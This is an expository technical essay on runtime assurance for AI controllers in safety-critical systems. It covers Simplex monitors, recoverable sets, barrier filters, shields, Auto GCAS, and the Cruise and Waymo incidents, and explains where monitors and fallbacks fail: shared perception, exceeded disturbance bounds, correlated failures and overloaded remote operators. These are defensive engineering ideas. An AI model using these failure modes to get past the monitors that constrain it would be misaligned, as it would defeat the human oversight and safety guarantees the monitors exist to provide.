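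The method began as a way to update control software in running machines. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers try out a new controller without trusting it. Their test case was a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, presented the architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, described the aim more broadly as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

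The design has an untrusted controller (here the AI), a trusted controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor relies on a recoverable set, the states from which engineers have proved the trusted controller can keep the system safe.

### The recoverable set

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to separate allowed states, in which the car has not hit the wall, from safe ones, in which it can still stop. A monitor that checked only whether the car was in an allowed state would act too late to prevent the crash.

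The monitor also has to allow for the AI's next move. Suppose the AI sets the acceleration ten times a second, up to 2 m/s². In one 0.1-second cycle the car could travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore take over unless the gap is at least 42.8 metres. A monitor that reads the AI's command can sometimes wait a little longer. If the AI commands a constant speed, a gap of 42 metres is enough.

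The proof that the car never hits the wall is by induction. Let *S* be the recoverable set, and suppose the car starts in *S*. In each cycle, the monitor calculates where the AI's command could take the car. If every possible next state is in *S*, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it applies the brakes, and engineers chose *S* so that braking from any state in *S* keeps the car in *S*. Either way, the car is in *S* at the start of the next cycle, and the same argument applies. *S* contains no collisions, so the car never hits the wall.

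The proof has these premises:

- The system starts in the recoverable set.
- The set excludes every forbidden state, and the trusted controller keeps the system inside it.
- The model predicts every next state that can occur. Disturbances, such as gusts or slippery patches, must therefore stay within an assumed bound.
- The monitor knows the current state, which requires working sensors.
- The monitor and the trusted controller compute correctly and on time, and the AI can't bypass them.

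None of these premises concerns the quality of the AI. If they hold, the car won't hit the wall even if a random number generator is driving. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the AI's authority, not verifying the AI. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the untrusted controller, so they can retrain a network as often as they like. Distribution shift also matters less, because it undermines the guarantee only when it breaks a premise. Ice on the road breaks the premise about the brakes, but a new kind of billboard that confuses only the network doesn't break any of them.

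Meeting the last premise takes some engineering, because neural networks usually run on large operating systems with unpredictable delays. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues put the AI in one virtual machine and all the safety-critical functions in another on the same chip. If the AI responds late or someone hacks its operating system, the safety functions keep running. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

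### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A monitor that can only switch controllers has to go straight from the AI's acceleration to full braking. If it returns control to the AI as soon as the car is safe, the two controllers can alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. A control barrier function avoids this by changing the AI's action only as much as safety requires.

The designer chooses a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. For the car, *h* is the gap minus the stopping distance. Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* when the controller takes action *u*. If the AI proposes action *a*, the filter picks the available action *u* that minimises

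‖*u* − *a*‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *k* *h*(*x*) ≥ 0,

where *k* is a positive constant. The first term of the condition is the rate at which *h* changes. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative. (Hobbs and colleagues allow any suitable increasing function of *h* in place of *k* *h*.)

For the car at 20 m/s, the condition limits acceleration to 5 × (*k* × (gap − 40) / 20 − 1). Negative values mean that the car must brake:

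| Gap to the wall | Highest acceleration with *k* = 1 | Highest acceleration with *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 2.5 m/s² | no effective limit |
| 60 m | 0 | no effective limit |
| 50 m | −2.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | −3.75 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 40 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

If the AI commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter with *k* = 1 starts to limit the acceleration at 68 metres and applies the brakes gradually. With *k* = 5, it starts at 45.6 metres and brakes much more abruptly. Both settings prevent a collision if the condition holds at every instant, but a controller that updates ten times a second needs an extra margin.

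Finding *h* is the hard part. The gap alone can't serve as *h*, because acceleration changes the speed first and the gap only afterwards, so the condition wouldn't contain *u*. Every recoverable state must also have an available action that satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking always satisfies it.

### Shields derived from a logical specification

Some systems move between distinct states and must follow rules about sequences of events. Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and then use software to derive a monitor, called a shield, from the rules.

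Suppose the hospital grid has wind power, a battery and one generator, which can carry the whole load but takes an hour to warm up. Each hour the AI decides whether to start it, and the wind may drop at any time. The specification is that the hospital always has power. The software works backwards from failure:

- With the generator off and the battery empty, a drop in the wind causes a blackout whatever the AI does.
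- With one hour of charge, leaving the generator off could lead to an empty battery. Starting it is safe, because the battery covers the warm-up.
- With two hours of charge, both choices are safe.

The shield therefore lets the AI decide whether to start the generator until one hour of charge remains, then forces it to do so. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the system avoids failure under these rules. Unlike an infinite penalty on unmet demand, the shield accounts for the warm-up time.

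A shield needs a precise specification. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a similar gate for changes that AI agents make to cloud infrastructure. Whether such a change is a mistake can depend on its meaning, and the paper acknowledges that the gate's assurance remains probabilistic.

### Checking a recovery plan at run time

So far, engineers have had to prove in advance that the fallback works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their system always stores a recovery plan, a sequence of commands that the monitor has already checked and that keeps the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be to pull over and stay there. Each cycle has four steps:

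1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A planner, which can itself be a neural network, proposes a recovery plan that starts with this command.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it, unless it is the last one, which the system repeats.

The induction now shows that the stored plan is always safe. The first stored plan is safe, and the monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. After the system carries out a command, the rest of the plan is safe from the new state. Neither the AI nor the planner needs to be correct. If the monitor runs out of time, it rejects the new plan and continues with the old one.

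A monitor that rejected every plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem that gives conditions under which the AI keeps full control. The theorem requires that the AI's commands always leave a way to recover, that the planner find a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the monitor accept every safe plan. If the planner misses a safe plan, the system loses performance but remains safe.

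They tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The planner used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

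With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made much larger detours than necessary. Checking actual plans let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes.

The monitor simulated a single predicted path for each F-16 plan, so the guarantee applies only if the aircraft follow the model exactly. Computing speed could also limit how far ahead the monitor can simulate. On a laptop, the simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Fifteen aircraft simulated one after another would run at less than four times real time, so the monitor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second cycle. With a processor for each aircraft, it could simulate about 110 seconds ahead.

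### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known example in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects aircraft from the errors of human pilots rather than those of an AI. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre (a roll to level wings, a 5 g pull and a climb) and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The autopilot takes over when waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground.

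Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the mission and to prevent collisions. One pilot's remark that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off helps explain why preventing collisions came last. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

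Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), and its *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the figures as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

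This is good evidence that runtime assurance saves lives, but Auto GCAS doesn't offer a worst-case guarantee. Its requirements prevent it from activating during landing or refuelling, at very low speeds or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also override it. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 hours of test flights. Even if all of them succeeded, we could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 530.

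### The taxiing demonstration

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which the untrusted component is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. This estimate guides the steering. Conventional monitors estimate the same distance using GPS, line detection in camera images and motion sensors. Software selects the monitor with the most reliable estimate, then commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

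The team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One had trained only on morning images and ran at 4 p.m., and another had trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but doesn't establish how reliable it is.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. In this demonstration they could, because GPS measures what the network estimates. The network is still useful because following the centreline takes more precision than detecting that an aircraft is about to leave the runway.

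### Violations and lost performance in simulation

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both safety and performance in tests that include balancing a pole on a moving cart. In that test, a controller trained by trial and error broke the safety limit in 23.0 percent of time steps and scored 88.5. With a barrier filter, it never broke the limit and scored 88.6. Penalising violations during training was much less effective. The controller still broke the limit in 21.8 percent of steps, and its average score fell to 54.4.

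The result comes from three training runs with ten test episodes each. With no violations in thirty episodes, the true violation rate could still be nearly one episode in ten, at 95 percent confidence. The study also treats the filter's prediction error as the main factor in how well the filter works across its test environments, which fits the induction's premise about the model.

A filter can reduce performance more when the AI hasn't learned to work with it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a controller and a filter together. When the researchers stopped training the controller through the filter, its score fell because it did not adapt to the corrections. A new controller trained with the finished filter was safe in 99.98 percent of tests in one environment and 100 percent in another. These are measured rates, and 99.98 percent still means two failures in 10,000 tests.

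### When the recoverable set is too hard to compute

One way to find a recoverable set is to divide the possible states into a grid of cells and work out which cells are recoverable. With 100 divisions per variable, the car's gap and speed give 10,000 cells. Mehmood and colleagues' model of a single F-16 has 16 variables, which would give 10³² cells.

The proof also works with a smaller set than the whole recoverable set, as long as the fallback keeps the system inside it. The monitor then intervenes earlier. Standard methods from control theory can find such a set for simple systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* warns that in complex systems, the set they find may be far smaller than the largest possible one.

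Another option is to check only the current state, by simulating the fallback from there until it reaches a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe. Auto GCAS and Black-Box Simplex both predict recoveries this way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three other methods that rely on a backup plan. Simulation made the fifteen-aircraft case manageable despite its 240 variables, but longer predictions are less accurate. When disturbances are possible, the monitor must also check every path they could produce. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for seven robots with simple dynamics, but they describe the same calculation as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

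*Human-AI Safety* (2024) points to progress in learning safe sets for systems with many variables. But a learned set has the same weakness as any other learned component. Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network before a monitor uses it. Black-Box Simplex avoids the problem by using learning only to propose plans, which the monitor checks.

### When a disturbance exceeds its bound

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², not the 5 m/s² in the model. The monitor takes over as designed, when the car is 40.8 metres from the wall and moving at 20.2 m/s. The car still hits the wall at 9 m/s, or about 33 km/h.

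The obvious remedy is to assume weaker brakes, so that the monitor takes over at 53 metres for braking of 4 m/s², or at 70 metres for 3 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a buffer around the recoverable set and a fallback that returns the system to the set if something pushes it out. Component failures are harder to cover because they can change how the system responds to every command. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, presents a version of Simplex for software and physical failures that occur together.

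None of these remedies covers every disturbance, since the brakes could fail completely. Engineers can estimate a bound on disturbances from data, such as with conformal prediction, but then both the bound and the safety guarantee hold only with some probability. A bound based on physical limits, such as a motor's maximum force, is more reliable.

### When the monitor intervenes too often

A monitor with very cautious assumptions may leave the AI almost nothing to do. At 20 m/s, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car ahead has a gap of 40 metres. If the monitor is designed for a car ahead that could stop instantly, it requires a gap of 42.8 metres, so it brakes. If it is designed for a car ahead that brakes no harder than 5 m/s², a gap of 2.8 metres is enough. The second assumption makes the AI far more useful, but it fails if the car ahead hits something.

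Better fallbacks can also reduce interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines several certified fallback controllers, because one may recover from states that another can't. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design, Neural Simplex, sends some information from the trusted controller to the AI to avoid needless takeovers. Synergistic Simplex extends this cooperation to perception.

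Chattering is easier to fix. The monitor can keep the fallback controller active until the system is well inside the recoverable set, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

Some needless interventions may be worth accepting. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA by Brat and Pai (2023), notes that a higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable when more is at stake. It is acceptable for an elevator door to reopen unnecessarily if this keeps it from closing on someone, but a fighter aircraft that pulls up needlessly during a low-level mission is a much more serious problem.

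### Aviation guidance

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, the first industry standard for runtime assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the ideas behind the revision. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the assurance level that the AI's task would normally require. Aviation's design assurance levels run from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. If the AI does a level A task, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A.

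Designers also list the conditions in which they want the AI to operate. Each condition requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, designers must build it or prohibit operation in those conditions. One goal of the standard is to let companies update the AI after certification without repeating most of the process.

Brat and Pai's recommendations largely agree with the standard. They add that whatever disables the AI should not also disable the monitor or the fallback, and that engineers should verify that the fallback works from any state in which it might have to take over.

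The two documents differ on how much assurance the AI itself needs. The ASTM standard allows functions that have not gone through the traditional assurance process, although it warns designers not to use a wrapper to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai want the normal assurance obligations to continue, because the AI and the wrapper could interact in hazardous ways.

Arithmetic also supports their position. Suppose a fallback fails once in a million uses. If the AI needs it every hour, the system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, the AI can need the fallback no more than once in 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without needing the fallback can establish that rate, provided that the tests resemble real use.

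## When the fallback is blind or has no safe action

The proof for switching controllers assumes that the monitor has the true state of the system and that the fallback has an action that keeps it safe. In the example of the car and the wall, the monitor had the exact distance to the wall. On a real road, it has to get that distance from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a neural network usually interprets the sensor data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that any such system calculates its behaviour from a model of the world. In self-driving cars, learned perception builds that model, and on the view they set out, nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

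### When one network feeds all three components

Suppose the AI, the monitor and the fallback all rely on the same vision network, and it misses a white lorry parked across the lane. The AI keeps its speed. The monitor calculates the stopping distance correctly, compares it with an empty road and leaves the AI in control. If something else triggered the fallback, it might pull over into the lorry. All three components work as designed and the proof is valid, but its premise that the system knows the state is false.

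The hospital grid is much less exposed to this problem. Engineers can calibrate the meters that measure voltage, frequency and generator output, and the monitor can read them without any learned component. The taxiing aircraft in Cofer's demonstration had GPS. Pedestrians don't carry transmitters, though, and no comparably simple instrument detects whether someone is standing in front of a car.

One option is to give the monitor its own sensors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which a separate channel checks whether the network can handle the current conditions. If the network was trained in good visibility, the channel could use a light sensor to trigger the fallback at dusk. Such a channel is inexpensive and easy to verify, but it only works if engineers already know what makes the network fail, and a light sensor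 would not react to stickers on a stop sign, for example.

Fenn and colleagues also report the opposite advice. Proponents of model-centred assurance argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, whose perception will surely be better than anything the monitor has. This argument has some merit, because a basic radar can have trouble telling a metal drain cover from a stopped car. If engineers set it to brake for both, the vehicle stops constantly, and if they set it to ignore both, it doesn't brake for the stopped car. Sharing the main system's better sensors avoids this problem, but it also exposes the monitor to their errors.

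A second reply is to accept learned perception but bound its error. If the estimated distance to the wall is never more than 2 metres too long, the monitor can take over at 44.8 metres instead of 42.8, and the proof works again. Fenn and colleagues discuss a theorem of this type for networks that draw a box around each object in an image. The standard measure of accuracy is the area where the drawn box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If this ratio never falls below a known value *t*, stretching each side of the drawn box by a factor of 2/*t* − 1 will always enclose the object. The factor is 1.5 for *t* = 0.8 and 3 for *t* = 0.5.

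As *t* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. The theorem covers badly placed boxes, but if the network misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no box to stretch and the guarantee doesn't apply. The range of *t* comes from the training images, so the guarantee also doesn't cover a new image with a worse overlap.

A third reply is to replace an uncertain estimate with the worst possible value. For example, if a network's estimate of how slippery the road is is too uncertain, the car assumes ice. Fenn and colleagues object that this requires a trustworthy uncertainty estimate, and networks can be confidently wrong. In versions that relax the threshold when the situation looks less risky, something must also recognise the situation, which is the perception problem again. The method also needs a worst-case value that still lets the system operate. A car can drive while assuming ice,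 but it would never move if it always assumed there was a pedestrian ahead.

### What a second channel is worth

Engineers often defend redundancy by multiplying failure rates. Suppose that in any hour the AI makes a dangerous error with probability 10⁻⁴, and the monitor cannot detect one with probability 10⁻⁵. If these events are independent, both happen in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁹, which is aviation's target.

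Now suppose 1 percent of the AI's failures also blind the monitor, perhaps because both depend on the same camera. The joint failure rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a thousand times worse. Improving the rest of the monitor barely helps, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from these shared failures.

To get back to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the operators would need to show that at most one in 100,000 AI failures blinds the monitor. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 AI failures, all caught by the monitor. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system. Engineers can speed this up by deliberately provoking AI failures, but they must then argue that the provoked failures resemble the natural ones.

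Removing every shared part does not make failures independent either. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller explained why in a 1989 paper on separately written versions of a program, which extended earlier work by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that a system built by method A fails in situation *x*, before anyone knows exactly which system the developers will produce, and let θ_B(*x*) be the same for method B. The developers work separately, so in any one situation the failures are independent. Averaged over all situations, however,

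probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose all the failures above happen in thick fog, which lasts about nine hours a year, or 0.1 percent of the time. For the overall rates to stay the same, the AI must fail in 10 percent of foggy hours and the monitor in 1 percent. Both then fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is as bad as with the shared camera, even though the teams never spoke to each other and the two systems share no parts.

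If both teams use the same method, the covariance is a variance, so it can't be negative. On average, their systems fail together at least as often as independent ones would. But Littlewood and Miller found that the covariance can be negative when the methods differ, so the systems can fail together less often than independent ones would. If the monitor failed only in heavy rain and the AI only in fog, they could fail together only when there was both heavy rain and fog. Finding a sensor with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than hiring a second team.

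In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann tested two networks that steer a simulated aircraft along a runway. The network that was better overall failed when a patch of dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, while the other was much less sensitive to dirt. A monitor can therefore switch to the second network when dirt appears on one of those parts, and to a conventional fallback when neither network is good enough. He and Schumann identified these parts through simulator runs, so confidence in whichever network the monitor picks is statistical. Both networks need the camera, so a completely covered lens would leave only the fallback.

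In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby published a different argument for very simple monitors. They consider the probability that the monitor contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails. Whether the monitor has a fault is settled before the journey starts and doesn't depend on the weather, so the probability that both the AI and the monitor fail is at most the AI's failure rate times the probability that the monitor has a fault. If the AI's failure rate is 10⁻⁴ and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, the bound is 10⁻⁶, without assuming that failures are independent. The argument works well for a monitor's logic but helps much less with perception, because a monitor with faultless software still leaves the AI in control if its sensor misses an obstacle.

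Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also reject simply multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, because a hard case can make them all fail at once.

### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian underneath it while carrying out its fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes two main ways its cars were designed to reduce risk after a collision. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it stopped. The choice depends on what the car hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

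The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, but less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

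Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors detected little more than her raised leg, so the software located her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. It classified the crash as a side impact and started a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but a map error had mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the car moved off to find a better place to stop.

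The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. A crude wheel check, unrelated to recognising people, ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into a degraded mode and made it stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

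Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The fallback ran as designed, but with false information about the car's surroundings. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, also criticises the fallback's goal, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Despite its name, the term only means a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, and the standard that defines it isn't presented as covering safety. Koopman argues that the car had enough evidence of a recent collision with a pedestrian to wait for a remote operator before moving. The operators connected when the car was already partway through the manoeuvre.

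Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the collision software on all 950 units. The company said the car would have stayed still with the updated version. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. On those figures, Cruise would have needed roughly 2 to 20 times as much road testing, on average, to reveal the problem once.

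### The Waymo stoppages

Waymo's cars had trouble for nearly the opposite reason during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Their fallback was to stop and ask for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm before proceeding. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

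This outage affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they requested confirmation faster than staff could respond, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Eventually Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. On a normal day, with a few hundred requests an hour, hardly any car waits long. If requests rise to 1,500 an hour, 900 are waiting after three hours, and a new one takes 45 minutes to reach an operator. The fallback works on every ordinary day and then fails for the whole fleet at once. The dependence is the same as in the fog example, because one event both makes the cars need help and makes help scarce.

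Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also pointed out that some robotaxis in photographs of the outage were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats each car separately. A proof that a stopped car can't hit anything doesn't cover whether stopped cars will block one another or how to clear them.

The effects extended to emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and agreed with officials that moving disabled cars depended too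 heavily on first responders, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems fair, but it means the safety of stopping depended on staffing levels, which no analysis of a single car would include.

Waymo's main technical change was to reduce how often its cars request remote help. A Waymo manager quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) said the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact remote staff. This removes a bottleneck by giving the learned driving system more authority in the same conditions where its designers had once wanted a person to check it.

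It also addresses only one of many causes of stopping. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies. In November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

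Cruise changed its software so that cars would stay put in situations where they had previously moved, while Waymo changed its so that cars would keep going where they had previously stopped. Both changes make sense because neither moving nor stopping is always safe. The fallback has to detect whether someone is under the car or an ambulance is behind it, using the perception system that the fallback was supposed to make less critical.

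### Systems that cannot stop

A car can stop in many situations without hurting anyone, but an aircraft in flight can't. Fenn and colleagues observe that one established aviation pattern, in which a monitor disconnects a misbehaving component, relies on an implicit assumption that losing a function is less serious than getting a wrong output from it. If the aircraft needs the function to stay in the air, losing it can be just as bad, so a backup has to take over and keep working until the aircraft has landed.

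When a system can't stop safely right away, its backup must be shown to work for longer and in more varied conditions. A car at 20 m/s needs its brakes for about 4 seconds to stop. If the braking system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance that it fails during the stop is about 10⁻⁹. A backup with the same failure rate that must fly an aircraft for three hours to the nearest airport has a 3 × 10⁻⁶ chance of failing on the way. It must also handle the weather, traffic and terrain it meets, which is most of the job the AI was meant to do.

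Fenn and colleagues mention a reduced "limp home" capability as one option. How much reduction is acceptable depends partly on how often the fallback has to take over. Auto GCAS's fallback flies a single manoeuvre and the pilot does the rest of the flying, so the system is not a counterexample.

Medical diagnosis often has no harmless default. Suppose a sepsis model gives no answer for 1,000 patients because they have unfamiliar records, and 7 percent of them have sepsis. If the hospital treats no answer as "no sepsis", 70 patients go without treatment they need, and if it treats no answer as "sepsis", 930 patients get antibiotics they don't need. Referring all of them to a doctor is better than either, provided that enough doctors are free. The same assumption about availability failed for Waymo's remote staff. Even when a doctor is free, the doctor's judgement has no worst-case guarantee.

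A more basic obstacle is that the safety proof for switching assumes the system starts inside the recoverable set. A patient who arrives with advanced sepsis may be in a state from which no treatment is certain to prevent death. That patient would then be outside the recoverable set, so the proof's induction would have no base case. One can still ask whether a decision gives the patient the best odds of survival, but that is a statistical question that a wrapper can't settle by proof.

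### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Robin Bloomfield and Rushby take these difficulties seriously but still favour guards. In their 2024 assurance report, they start from the traditional principle that engineers need an almost complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They argue that designers should therefore trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. In their 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they complain that attention has been moving from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they argue is the wrong direction.

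The rival view is that the learned component itself must be shown to be trustworthy. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes measuring properties such as a learned sensor's accuracy, and using the uncertainty in each measurement to express how much confidence the evidence supports. It also acknowledges that safety is mostly meaningful for a whole system, so these measurements can support a safety argument but can't replace it.

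The best argument for the rival view is shared perception. If every part of a system relies on one network to detect pedestrians, and the network dangerously misses one at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, no monitor or fallback that uses the same network can bring the system's rate below that. The designers must improve the network or find another way to detect pedestrians. Aviation practice already requires some trust in the component. Fenn and colleagues report that current processes would let a wrapper at design assurance level A reduce the requirement on the AI only to level C, and would require the wrapper to detect every failure condition of the AI in all operating conditions. They doubt that either requirement can currently be met for machine learning.

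Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this, including that guards for a self-driving car usually need learned perception of their own, and they describe the two positions as ends of a spectrum. They look for ways to reduce the trust such guards require, including diverse channels and very narrow operating domains, in which engineers assess perception for one small set of conditions at a time. A guard might only have to detect whether anything solid is in the lane ahead, without recognising what it is. That is still a perception problem, but a much smaller one than driving, and engineers can write down what a correct answer would be.

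The disagreement therefore matters most where answering a simpler question is not enough to keep the system safe. The hospital grid can rely largely on guards because meters measure its state and a generator serves as its fallback. After the Cruise collision, the car needed to detect the person underneath it, and detecting a solid object in the lane ahead would not have been enough. A sensor under the chassis might have been enough, but someone would have had to anticipate that accident to install one.

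## Checking each answer instead of the model

Engineers don't need to assess an AI if they can check each of its answers before anyone acts on it. For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,633 by hand can take many trial divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. That multiplication proves the factors are correct, regardless of how they were found.

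In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea into a method called program checking. A small program, the checker, receives the input and the black box's answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a tiny, known probability. Engineers have to prove soundness only for the checker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the black box's training data or on how unfamiliar the input is. If distribution shift makes the black box wrong more often, the checker rejects more of its answers.

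Namjoshi and Zuck point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that a checker is sound even if it rejects everything. The black box still has to be right often enough to be worth using.

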